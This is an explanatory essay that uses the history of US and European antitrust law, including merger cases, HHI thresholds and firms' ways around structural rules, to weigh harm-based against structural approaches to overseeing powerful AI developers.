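# Should AI oversight penalize proven harms or protect structural safeguards? Lessons from antitrust

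## Two ways to oversee powerful AI, and the antitrust precedent

Governments can oversee powerful AI with two kinds of rule. One lets them act only on evidence that an AI system or its developer has harmed someone or probably will. The other protects certain conditions, such as the presence of several independent developers, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Antitrust law has used both kinds of rule since the United States passed its first federal antitrust statute in 1890, so it offers a long record of how each performs.

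Suppose three firms supply most of the AI models that businesses use. Prices are falling, the models improve every few months, and no customer can show they have been harmed. Two of the three then agree to merge. A regulator who must prove harm has to show that the merger would raise prices, worsen the models or hurt people in some other measurable way. Without that evidence, the merger goes ahead. A regulator who may protect market structure can block the merger because it would cut the main suppliers from three to two, without having to forecast prices. A market this concentrated is plausible. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US firms building the most advanced systems at five to ten.

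### The harm test and the structural rule

A harm test allows action only when someone shows that a measurable injury has occurred or is likely. Antitrust lawyers call such rules effects-based. A structural rule protects or forbids an arrangement, such as a market share, an ownership tie, or a division of control, without proof of injury in the case at hand. Legislators who write a structural rule usually judge that a certain arrangement leads to harm often enough, or to harm grave enough, that proving it each time is not worth the expense or delay. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether harm should be proved in every case or once for a whole class of arrangements.

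Some rules fall between the two approaches. Under a structural presumption, the authority treats a finding of market concentration as proof of likely harm unless the firm presents evidence that harm is unlikely.

People often confuse this choice with whether to act before an event or after it, which lawyers call *ex ante* and *ex post*. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI measures by this timing. Licensing, testing before release and limits on what models can do are preventive, while incident reporting and orders to take content down are responsive. Liability lawsuits do some of both, since the prospect of paying damages makes firms more careful. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when nobody can undo the harm, as with election interference, or when it happens too fast for a remedy, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But prevention requires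 lawmakers to predict harm from a technology with a vast range of applications, and it may restrict harmless activity. Responding later lets a society learn from what went wrong, but victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation through slow and expensive proceedings.

Whether oversight acts before or after the event does not settle whether its rule should be based on harm or on structure. A regulator who holds back a model because tests indicate that it would help novices build weapons is applying a harm test before the event. A court that split up a long-established firm solely because of its market share would be applying a structural rule after the event. Antitrust law operates both before and after the event. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring method for AI policy texts, classes antitrust as largely *ex post* and driven by enforcement,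 but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, describes merger law as "generally forward-looking". A merger review based on predicted price rises applies a harm test before the harm occurs.

A separate argument is whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate it with two bills that never became law. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Texas's HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected a person's access to services or opportunities such as jobs, banking or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan would put less weight on both approaches and regulate the developer as a firm, for example any firm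 that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

That trigger looks structural because it depends on size, not injury. But it only determines who has duties. It does not limit how large a developer may grow or set how many developers there must be, and the duties themselves may or may not depend on proof of harm. Some AI rules also fit neither definition. A duty to write a safety plan, for example, applies before any injury occurs but does not protect a particular arrangement.

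### Pluralism, contestability and distributed control

Structural proposals for AI mostly aim to protect one or more of three conditions. One is pluralism, the existence of several independent developers, models and overseers, so that no single one's failure or capture decides the outcome. If a hospital checks one developer's diagnostic model against another's, a fault in either may come to light. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that where there are many developers, others may catch what one misses, and one developer's error is likely to do less damage than a dominant firm's. They also note that competitive pressure can lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that regulators find dozens of firms harder to watch than a few.

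Ten AI products from ten companies are not independent, and provide very little pluralism, if all ten run on the same underlying model. Products can also share a dependence much further down the supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein trace the supply of advanced AI chips from a handful of designers, through an even smaller number of manufacturers, to a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines the manufacturers rely on.

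Writers on AI use "contestability" in two senses. In economics it means the ease with which a rival can enter a market and displace the incumbent. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses this sense. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and a firm that controls it could give its own products faster or better service than it gives competitors that build on the same model. The paper proposes requiring such a firm to offer equal service quality, disclose how it routes requests and deal on non-discriminatory terms, to preserve contestability before the firm's power becomes entrenched. The proposal is not purely structural, because these duties would begin only once observable evidence indicated that the firm had become a gatekeeper. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cautions that several competing applications do not guarantee contestability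 if they depend on the same cloud, chips or model.

In law and AI governance, contestability means that affected people can challenge a decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant has it if she can find out why an automated system turned her down and appeal to someone with power to reverse the decision. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed extending contestability from single decisions to the design of systems. Developers of systems that learn by trial and error would publish a running record of what each system optimises for and why, so that outsiders could dispute those choices in court. This kind of contestability is independent of market contestability, since a monopolist may run an excellent appeals process and a market full of new entrants may give a rejected applicant nobody to complain to.

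Under distributed control, no single person or body can direct a powerful AI system without others' consent or knowledge. For example, a developer might require two separate teams to approve any change to its most capable model's instructions, and keep a record that an outside auditor could read. Distributed control differs from pluralism, since one dominant developer could divide authority carefully inside the firm, while five rival developers could each answer to their own founder. Concentrated control is also a concern in government. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which argues for checks on institutional power over AI, favours independent oversight bodies that can compel evidence, but warns that too much centralisation creates a brittle single point of failure when the central authority makes a mistake.

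### The antitrust laws in outline

Antitrust law is named after the trusts, the legal devices through which American industrialists of the late nineteenth century brought separate companies under common ownership. Congress responded with the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", as well as monopolising a market or attempting to. Read literally, the first part would forbid almost all business, since even two people who form a partnership restrain trade between themselves. In the 1911 case that broke up John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, the Supreme Court held that the Act reaches only unreasonable restraints.

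The distinction between the rule of reason and per se rules grew out of that holding. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its business justifications and benefits, case by case. Under a per se rule, the practice is illegal outright, and the defendant cannot justify it. The FTC lists price fixing, market division among competitors and bid rigging as clear examples. The rule of reason is a harm test. A per se rule resembles a structural rule because it requires no proof of injury in the case at hand, but it forbids a kind of conduct and does not regulate market structure.

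Congress passed two more statutes in 1914. The Federal Trade Commission Act created the FTC and banned "unfair methods of competition". The Clayton Act dealt with particular practices, and its section 7 prohibits a merger if the result "may be" a substantial loss of competition or a step towards monopoly. Much of antitrust history concerns whether the word "may" requires the government to show that prices will probably rise, or only that the merger removes a condition on which competition depends. The Department of Justice and the FTC set out their current reading in the *Merger Guidelines*, which they issued jointly in 2023. According to the guidelines, section 7 is meant to stop anticompetitive tendencies in their incipiency, so the agencies assess risk rather than calculate precise effects. They presume that a merger between competitors is harmful if it significantly increases concentration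 in an already highly concentrated market, and the merging firms may rebut the presumption.

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share civil enforcement of federal antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private parties can also sue and recover three times their losses, and the FTC notes that they bring most antitrust suits.

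In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has since defended having two agencies do overlapping work, although Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now just as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. By the definition of pluralism above, the country still has two federal overseers, but they have lost much of their independence from each other. The states remain outside presidential control. During the first half of 2026 their attorneys general took on Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery and the broadcaster Nexstar's planned purchase of a rival, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger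 Work In First Half Of 2026*.

### From structure to consumer harm and back to dispute

Enforcement was sporadic until the late 1930s, when President Franklin Roosevelt's administration turned to antitrust as a remedy for the Depression. *The Digital Gorilla* describes that policy as an effort to preserve pluralism in economic life and to keep private firms from acquiring something close to sovereign power. From the 1940s to the early 1970s, courts took a structural approach, looking at how concentrated a market was and giving little credence to defendants' claims of efficiency. Justice William Douglas made the political case in a 1948 dissent: "Industrial power should be decentralized." He considered concentrated industry an evil in itself because it left the fortunes of many people to the judgement of a few. Congress tightened section 7 in 1950, and merging firms seldom won in the Supreme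 Court for the next two decades.

The change came from economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, both later federal judges. They argued that many of the practices courts were condemning had efficient explanations and left buyers better off. In 1974 the government lost a merger case in the Supreme Court for the first time in more than 25 years. Three years later the Court moved the non-price restrictions that manufacturers place on their dealers from per se illegality to the rule of reason. From the late 1970s the consumer welfare standard, the best-developed harm test in competition law, prevailed. Under it, judges assess conduct by its effect on consumers, mostly through price, output and quality.

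That settlement has been in dispute again since the late 2010s. In a 2018 book, the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators, a harm that price studies would not detect. The 2023 guidelines, which presume that mergers in concentrated markets are harmful, moved federal policy part of the way back towards structure. In February 2025 the FTC, under its new Republican chair, Ferguson, announced that the guidelines would stay in force, saying that constant turnover damages an agency's credibility. *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called the underlying worry about concentration misplaced. *Meet the New FTC*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that the guidelines had abandoned consumer welfare for an outdated reliance on market shares.

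The European Union has gone further for the largest digital platforms. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 places standing obligations on firms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, and the Commission does not have to prove harm each time.

### What the precedent can show

Antitrust is a useful precedent because one body of law has governed powerful private firms under both approaches. The main words of the Sherman Act have not changed since 1890, and the decisive "may" in section 7 of the Clayton Act has been there since 1914, but judges and agencies have changed what proof they demand. The comparison is imperfect because the economy and economics also changed over those decades, and an overcharge is easier to repay than some of the injuries people fear from AI. Still, it is a rare chance to see both kinds of rule applied to similar firms.

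Writers on AI already draw on both antitrust approaches. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for structural tools because parts of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated. Gilbert and colleagues looked to the rule of reason as a model for weighing design choices within an AI system.

Comparing the approaches fairly requires asking the same questions about each. What evidence did it require before anyone could act, and who had to produce that evidence? Which injuries did it miss, and which harmless firms did it stop? How did firms game it, satisfying the letter of the test while defeating its purpose, sometimes by shaping the evidence the test relied on? Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of gaming under any AI rule that applies above a set amount of training computation, because developers would have reason to keep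 their models just below the line.

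## What evidence antitrust's structural rules demanded, and what they missed

In the 1960s the US government could stop a merger between competitors by presenting a market definition and a table of sales figures. The Supreme Court developed this rule between 1962 and 1966 by interpreting section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress had tightened in 1950. Courts and agencies still use a weaker form of it.

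### How a market share became proof

In *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the shoe manufacturer Brown's purchase of Kinney, the country's largest independent chain of family shoe stores. The justices read "may be" in section 7 to mean that Congress cared about probabilities, not certainties. They cited a Senate report explaining that a law against restraints of trade in their early stages could not work if it required proof of actual injury.

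To define the market, the Court asked which products buyers treat as substitutes, and looked for practical signs such as distinct customers, distinct prices and separate factories. Brown wanted narrower categories, arguing that "a little boy does not wear a little girl's black patent leather pump". The justices used only men's, women's and children's shoes, because Brown's share of children's shoes was between about 5% and 6.5% however finely they divided the trade.

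Those shares were small, and the Court relied heavily on where the industry was heading. Manufacturers were buying retailers and filling the shops with their own shoes. In the Court's view, the competition that remained in an industry could not protect a merger if the trend was towards oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers.

This reasoning required judges to study an industry at length. A year later the Court shortened the inquiry in *Philadelphia National Bank*, a challenge to a merger between the second- and third-largest banks in the Philadelphia area. Applied Antitrust's *Antitrust Law* course materials cover the case in detail, and the steps of that shorter inquiry are still recognisable in merger litigation.

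The Court defined the market as commercial banking in four counties around the city. The two banks held about 21% and 16% of the area's bank assets, and their merger would have raised the combined share of the two largest banks from 44% to 59%. The Court held that a merger that gives one firm an "undue percentage" of the market and significantly increases concentration is so likely to lessen competition that a court must stop it. These figures shifted the burden to the banks, who could save the merger only with evidence "clearly showing" that it was unlikely to harm competition.

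The Court held that a 30% share was clearly enough to count as undue, but did not say how small a share could be and still qualify. It was more cautious than the economists and lawyers it cited. Carl Kaysen and Donald Turner had proposed 20%, as had George Stigler, later a leading figure of the Chicago School, and Jesse Markham had proposed 25%. The justices gave practical reasons for the shortcut: the economic data were "both complex and elusive", businesses needed to know where they stood, and an unlimited economic investigation could defeat what Congress intended.

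The banks had difficulty meeting this burden. Other bankers testified that competition was vigorous, but the Court gave this little weight because small banks in a concentrated market may be content to follow the large ones. The Court also refused to excuse the merger on the grounds that the merged bank could compete better with New York banks for large loans or might bring business to Philadelphia. It wrote that Congress had banned anticompetitive mergers, "the benign and the malignant alike".

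### From presumption to near-prohibition

Lower courts soon treated the presumption as conclusive, according to Applied Antitrust, and the Supreme Court went further than its own formula. In *Von's Grocery* (1966) it undid a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains whose combined share was 7.5%, or 8.9% by the trial court's count. The trial judge had found about 4,000 separate businesses running some 4,800 grocery stores, easy entry, and prices that competition had pushed down "about as far as possible". Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, disputed little of this and did not apply the Philadelphia presumption. He relied on the decline in single-store owners, from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, and on a series of acquisitions by chains.

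Chain acquisitions and the decline in single-store owners were only loosely connected. Between 1949 and 1958, nine of the twenty largest chains bought 126 stores from smaller competitors, equal to less than a tenth of the fall of 1,547 in single-store owners. Most of the other owners presumably closed or expanded. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in these cases was that "the Government always wins".

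The evidence could be very thin. When the government challenged the brewer Pabst's purchase of its rival Blatz, it told the trial judge to expect 71 witnesses but called none. It rested its case on the second day, after submitting 260 exhibits and reading out some depositions. The judge dismissed the complaint because the two brewers together sold under 5% of the country's beer at the time of the deal. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 1966. Justice Black wrote that the government did not need "an army of expert witnesses" to prove the boundaries of a market.

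Richard Posner, one of the Chicago critics, helped make this law. He drafted the Philadelphia opinion as a law clerk to Justice William Brennan and later argued *Von's* for the government.

In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Court again gave merging companies a real chance to rebut a case based on market share. The two coal producers had 15.1% and 8.1% of Illinois output, more than enough to condemn the merger under the 1960s decisions. But the acquired company had already committed its reserves to electric utilities under long contracts at fixed prices, so it could no longer win new business or influence what others charged. The Court let the deal stand because the company's past sales did not reliably show how strongly it could compete in the future.

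In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington set out the sequence that most judges now follow. The government uses market shares to establish the presumption, the firms respond with evidence that the shares are misleading, and the government must then persuade the judge, with further evidence if needed.

### One merger under four sets of guidelines

The agencies have published their own thresholds since 1968, which do not bind courts but are often cited by judges. The 1968 guidelines came out while Turner, who co-wrote the 20% proposal, was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They relied on the four-firm ratio, the combined share of the four largest sellers, which ignores how those four divide the market. The ratio is 75% whether the four hold 70%, 2%, 2% and 1% or 19%, 19%, 19% and 18%.

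In 1982 the Justice Department switched to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the leaders in the two markets just described contribute about 4,900 and 1,400 points.

In a market where one firm has 30%, others have 20%, 15% and 10%, and five more have 5% each, the HHI is 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + (5 × 25) = 1,750. If the firm with 20% buys the firm with 10%, their contributions of 400 and 100 are replaced by 900, and the index rises by 400 to 2,150. In general, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² − (*a*² + *b*²) = 2*ab*. A merger between two of the 5% firms would add 50.

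| Guidelines | Threshold that matters here | The 20% firm buys the 10% firm (HHI 2,150) | One 5% firm buys another (HHI 1,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four largest firms hold about 75% or more, and a firm with 15% buys one with 1%, or a firm with 4% buys another with 4% | Challenge | Challenge |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800 after the merger, and a rise of 100 or more | Challenge likely | Challenge unlikely |
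| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 | Scrutiny, but no presumption of harm | Ordinarily no further analysis |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100, or a merged share above 30% and a rise of more than 100 | Presumption of harm | No presumption |

The market is the same in every row. Between 2010 and 2023 the agencies would have studied the larger merger, and the government would have carried the burden from the start. Under the rule in force since December 2023, the firms would have to explain why the merger is harmless. The merger falls under this rule only because of the index, since the merged firm would have exactly 30% of the market and the separate market-share test requires more.

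The choice of threshold does not affect extreme cases. If three AI suppliers of equal size became two, as in the previous section's opening example, the HHI would rise from about 3,300 to about 5,600, and the deal would fail under every edition. *Von's* is extreme in the other direction. Using the trial court's shares, the merger added about 39 points in a market whose index could not have exceeded 890. It would have passed even the ordinary 1968 thresholds, which began at a 5% firm buying another 5% firm in less concentrated markets, unless the agency had also found a trend towards concentration.

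Ferguson, the FTC's chair, kept the 2023 guidelines that his agency shares with the Department of Justice, describing them as largely a restatement of earlier editions and case law. That is a fair description relative to the 1982 edition, since the 2023 guidelines restored its concentration threshold of 1,800, but much less fair relative to the 2010 edition. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide last updated in July 2026, reports that the 2023 guidelines continue to shape reviews and enforcement priorities.

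Government lawyers are also using them in court. The FTC sued to stop Henkel, the German maker of Loctite adhesives, from buying its rival Liquid Nails for $725 million. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency alleged an increase in concentration that was presumptively unlawful under both the 2023 guidelines and the Philadelphia decision. The FTC also argued in its complaint that the two brands were each other's closest competitor, and that losing this rivalry broke the law "independent of market-share analysis". A federal judge in New York blocked the deal on August 14, 2026, after a seven-day trial, the FTC announced.

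### Why lawmakers wanted rules about structure

The practical arguments for structural rules are that they are predictable and inexpensive to apply. A company that knows its own market share and its target's can estimate its legal position before it signs anything, if it can guess how the government will define the market. The Pabst trial shows how little the government might have to spend. But cases that were inexpensive to prove could still take years. The Los Angeles chains merged in March 1960, after a judge refused to delay them, and the Supreme Court ordered them separated six years later. By the time the Court ruled on Pabst, the company had long since closed the Blatz brewery.

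Many supporters cared at least as much about power as about prices. Louis Brandeis, who advised Woodrow Wilson on antitrust before joining the Supreme Court in 1916, thought that few giant companies owed their size to efficiency. He also doubted that people could be politically free if one employer had absolute control over their working lives. In the congressional debates that led to the 1950 amendment, Representative Emanuel Celler, one of its two sponsors, read out a report that blamed German industrial monopolies for helping Hitler to power. The FTC had warned in 1948 that if concentration went unchecked, either giant corporations would take over the country or the government would have to regulate them directly.

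Antitrust's structural rules had stronger political support than factual support. In 1950 the economists John Lintner and J. Keith Butters re-examined the merger wave of the 1940s and found that it had contributed little to concentration in manufacturing.

European lawmakers got their own version of the argument from the ordoliberals, a group of German lawyers and economists around Walter Eucken and Franz Böhm at Freiburg in the 1930s. The ordoliberals had watched cartels flourish with the approval of German courts and then seen the state absorb them. They concluded that a free society needs an economic constitution, meaning general rules that prevent both officials and private firms from directing the market. Böhm called competition the most ingenious instrument in history for stripping people of power.

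This thinking influenced Germany's competition statute of 1957. In 1973 the legislature added a presumption that a firm with a third of a market dominates it, and raised the figure to 40% in 2013. The EU's highest court held in 1973 that the treaty's ban on abuse of dominance covers practices that hurt consumers indirectly, by damaging the structure of competition. Dominance is lawful in this tradition, but it brings extra duties, so a dominant firm can break the law with conduct that would be harmless in a small one.

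The American revival is called neo-Brandeisian. Its best-known case is *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, a 2017 article that Lina Khan wrote as a law student. She argued that Amazon could keep prices low for years while it gained control of the warehouses, delivery services and marketplace on which its rivals depended, so a regulator who watched only prices would see nothing wrong. Her proposed remedies included a presumption that a dominant platform selling below cost is engaged in predation, and tighter limits on such a platform's purchases of suppliers and distributors. Khan later chaired the FTC when it issued the 2023 merger guidelines. She and Tim Wu, whose warning about lobbying the previous section described, both argued for a return to strict merger control and large breakups. On the mainstream economics blog Conversable Economist, *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) also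 includes the political influence of large firms and their rich owners among the justifications for tougher policy.

If political power is the concern, though, market share is an odd measure. A company with 5% of every market in the country would be enormous but would add little to the HHI of any of them, while a small town with only one pharmacy has a pharmacy market with an HHI of 10,000. The political argument seems to support limits on absolute size or lobbying better than it supports the presumption the courts adopted.

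### Efficiency and the protection of rivals

Robert Bork made the opposing case in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). In *Brown Shoe*, the Supreme Court had accepted that manufacturer-owned shops could undersell independent ones, and that Congress would tolerate occasional higher costs and prices to keep industry decentralised. In Bork's view, customers were therefore paying to keep less efficient shops in business. He thought most mergers between firms with modest market shares could not create market power, so the most likely reason for them was that the buyer expected to run the business better.

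Joe Bain compared 42 American manufacturing industries over the years 1936 to 1940. He found in 1951 that leading companies earned average profits of 11.8% in industries where eight firms made more than 70% of sales, against 7.5% elsewhere. Many economists took the gap as a sign that concentration made collusion easier. In 1973 the economist Harold Demsetz challenged the economics behind the structural rules by offering another explanation for the gap. If some firms have lower costs, they will grow, their industry will become concentrated, and they will earn high profits without colluding.

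Collusion that raises the market price should increase the profits of every seller, including small firms, whereas superior efficiency should increase only the profits of the firms that have it. Using tax data for 1963, Demsetz found that small firms earned no more in concentrated industries than in others, while the largest firms did earn more. This does not rule out collusion, because small firms with high costs could benefit from a higher price and still report low profits. But it does show that harm cannot simply be inferred from concentration.

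Demsetz's objection mattered most for proposals to break up existing firms. In 1968 a White House task force recommended a law to split companies with more than 15% of an industry in which four or fewer firms had held 70% for years. Bork, a member of the task force, dissented, and Congress never passed the proposal. The objection has less force against merger rules, since a merger gives a firm market share it did not win by serving customers better.

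The 1960s rules also left almost no room for gains from scale. Oliver Williamson showed in 1968 why this could be costly. Suppose a merger raises prices by 5% and buyers respond by purchasing 10% less. The value lost on the purchases they give up is about half of 5% times 10%, or 0.25% of sales. Because the merged firm saves on everything it still sells, cutting its costs by slightly more than 0.25% would cover the loss.

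The calculation assumes that prices equaled cost before the merger. It also treats the extra 5% that remaining customers pay as a neutral transfer to shareholders, which many lawyers would dispute. Still, the 1968 guidelines rejected claims of savings in all but exceptional circumstances. By 2010 the agencies would credit savings that the firms could verify and could not obtain without merging. The 2010 guidelines, reprinted in Applied Antitrust, add that efficiencies "almost never justify a merger to monopoly".

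### When the market definition decides the case

A company's market share depends on how the market is defined, so the parties to a merger case dispute the definition. When the aluminium producer Alcoa bought Rome Cable in 1959, their combined share was 32.8% of bare aluminium conductor, 29.1% of all aluminium conductor, 16.3% of insulated aluminium conductor, 3.2% of all conductor, or 1.6% of insulated conductor of either metal. The trial judge used the first and last of these definitions and found no violation, since Rome made hardly any bare conductor. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, chose all aluminium conductor and ordered the companies to separate, although Rome had added only 1.3 points to Alcoa's share. In that market, the merger raised the HHI concentration index by about 72, too little for the merger to be presumed illegal today.

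In 1945 Judge Learned Hand considered whether Alcoa had a monopoly of aluminium ingot. Its share was 90%, 64% or 33%, depending on whether he counted recycled metal and the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories. Hand chose the definition that gave 90%, which he thought was enough for a monopoly. He thought 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough.

The worked example is just as sensitive. Suppose its customers could buy equally well from many tiny foreign sellers whose combined sales equal those of the nine firms. Each firm's share halves, the HHI after the merger falls from 2,150 to just under 540, and the increase caused by the merger falls from 400 to 100. No edition of the guidelines since 1982 would presume harm. The 1968 guidelines would still have called for a challenge, because a firm with 10% would be buying one with 5%.

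In 1982 the Justice Department tried to make the choice of market less arbitrary with a thought experiment. Officials start with a product and ask whether a single company that controlled all of it could profitably raise the price by a small amount, usually 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, officials add the closest substitute and ask again. The test gives both sides the same question to argue over, but it fails when a monopolist has already raised its price as far as it profitably can. Any further increase would then drive customers to poor substitutes, so the test includes those substitutes and defines the market too broadly.

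Market definition still takes up much of the time in court. *Loctite, Liquid Nails owners dispute FTC market definition at US trial* (Kowarski, 2026) reports that the adhesive makers spent their opening statements attacking the agency's market, which covered only cartridges sold by big-box retailers. In its suit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, the FTC defined a market for apps that connect friends and family. Judge James Boasberg counted TikTok as a competitor and held in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved a monopoly. The agency appealed in January 2026 (Chambers), more than thirteen years after Meta bought Instagram.

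### Collusion among many sellers, and the IBM suit

A concentration threshold cannot detect a cartel with many members, because it measures only the number of sellers and their market shares. In 1994 the finance scholars William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded shares on NASDAQ, a stock market where many dealers quoted prices for each share. Dealers could quote in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 shares they almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the findings, dealers in several of the best-known shares abruptly began to use odd eighths, and the gap narrowed. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle claims by investors.

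Concentration is still relevant to collusion. George Hay and Daniel Kelley studied the price-fixing cases that the Justice Department won between 1963 and 1972 and found that most involved few firms in concentrated industries. The larger conspiracies tended to operate through a trade association.

Structure can also change faster than a court can act. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising general-purpose computers and asked for a breakup. The Sherman Act requires a monopolist to have acquired or kept its position by improper conduct, so the case was not purely structural. But the government's claim depended on IBM having a dominant share of a market that the government's lawyers had to define. IBM wanted the market to include smaller machines, equipment makers and leasing companies, which would have made its share much smaller.

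The IBM trial began in 1975 and ran for about 700 days, producing more than 100,000 pages of transcript. During that time minicomputers took business from mainframes and the first personal computers went on sale. IBM launched its own in August 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. In January 1982 William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, dropped the suit as "without merit".

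Wu and others dispute the usual lesson that the market constrained IBM when the lawsuit could not. In June 1969, five months after the complaint, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies a market. Wu argues that fear of the suit also made IBM more willing to buy parts of its personal computer from other companies. IBM had other commercial reasons for both decisions, so it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed. Any benefit from the lawsuit came from the pressure of litigation, not from a judgment about IBM's market share.

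### What later studies found on concentration and prices

Demsetz's criticism applied to comparisons of profits across industries, where costs and accounting methods vary. Economists therefore turned to prices for one product in different local markets, such as groceries in different cities. Richard Schmalensee reviewed this literature in 1989 and found that prices within an industry tend to be higher where sellers are more concentrated, but that concentration is only weakly related to profits across industries. Local comparisons can also mislead, because a place where doing business is expensive may have both high prices and few firms.

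Studies of completed mergers come closer to regulators' question. Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken (2010) chose five mergers of consumer brands that the agencies had allowed after a close review. They used checkout records to compare the merged brands' prices with those of products that the mergers should not have affected, such as stores' own brands. Prices rose in four of the five cases, typically by 3% to 7%. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman later studied a much broader set of packaged-goods mergers and found an average price rise of about 1.5%, with large differences between deals. The agencies had allowed all of these mergers, so the results cannot show how blocked mergers would have affected prices.

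In 2008 Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest American brewers, formed a joint venture. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found that both the venture and its larger rival, Anheuser-Busch, raised prices by roughly 6% relative to imported beer soon afterwards, which they interpreted as a sign of softer competition between the two. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg compared regions of the country and found that, in the average region, greater concentration raised prices by about 2%, but shorter shipping distances offset nearly all of the increase. The two findings are compatible, because comparing regions cannot detect a price rise that happened everywhere at once.

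Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston (2022) asked whether the thresholds themselves make sense. In a standard model where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each firm's profit margin equals its market share divided by the price sensitivity of demand. If that sensitivity is 1.5 in the worked example, the firms with 20% and 10% of the market have margins of 13.3% and 6.7%, while a firm with 30% would want a margin of 20%. To keep the price unchanged, the merged firm's costs would have to fall from an average of 88.9% of the price to 80%, a cut of 10%. The shares of the other seven firms do not affect this calculation. Nocke and Whinston concluded that the rise in the HHI is a good guide to harm, that its level is a poor one, and that the 2010 thresholds were probably too lenient.

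The 2023 guidelines lowered the thresholds but still tested the level of concentration as well as the increase. If the other 70% of the market belonged to seventy firms with 1% each, the HHI after the merger would be only 970. The government would have no presumption against the merger, although in the model the merged firm would need the same 10% saving to keep its price from rising.

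## How firms got round structural rules

The structural presumption can stop a merger only if officials learn of the deal in time and recognise it as a merger between competitors. Companies that wanted to grow therefore had reason to buy firms in other industries, keep purchases small enough to escape notice, or absorb a rival without formally buying it. When officials objected, some companies offered to sell a few overlapping businesses and kept the rest of the deal. Companies' intent to avoid the rule is often hard to establish, and some of these moves complied with both the letter and the purpose of the law.

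### Buying outside the industry

By the late 1960s, a large American company that bought a competitor could expect to lose in the Supreme Court. Many companies bought businesses in unrelated industries instead and became known as conglomerates. ITT, which made telephone equipment, acquired the car rental company Avis, the Sheraton hotel chain and the bakery behind Wonder Bread. Such purchases leave market shares unchanged, so merger rules based on shares did not apply to them.

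Whether this counts as gaming the rules depends on their purpose. ITT complied if Congress wanted competition among sellers, but defeated the purpose if Congress wanted to limit corporate power, as Celler's speeches suggest. Richard Nixon had won the presidency on a pro-business platform, but his administration tried aggressively to block the conglomerates' mergers, according to Financial History (2026). Leaders of the business establishment also felt threatened by the conglomerates, it adds. ITT settled its case in 1971 by agreeing to sell Avis and several other businesses, but kept the insurer Hartford.

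Matsusaka (1996), in *Did Tough Antitrust Enforcement Cause the Diversification of American Corporations?*, concluded that antitrust played a minor role in the conglomerate wave. Many people have argued that strict enforcement pushed companies out of their own industries. If so, large mergers should have crossed industry lines more often than small ones, because small deals attracted less antitrust attention. Matsusaka checked 549 acquisitions from 1968 and found diversification equally common in large and small deals. Companies also diversified in other industrial countries where antitrust was loose.

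The comparison by size could miss an effect of the law, because lawyers may have warned off small buyers as well after a ruling as strict as *Von's*. The foreign evidence does not have this weakness. Some American companies may have diversified because of antitrust, but the wave would probably have come anyway.

### Staying below the reporting threshold

Until 1976, companies did not have to tell the government about a merger. Senator Philip Hart complained that officials learned of deals from the press and might miss any that the *Wall Street Journal* did not report. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how rivals merged quietly and combined their operations before anyone could object. El Paso, a gas company, bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court.

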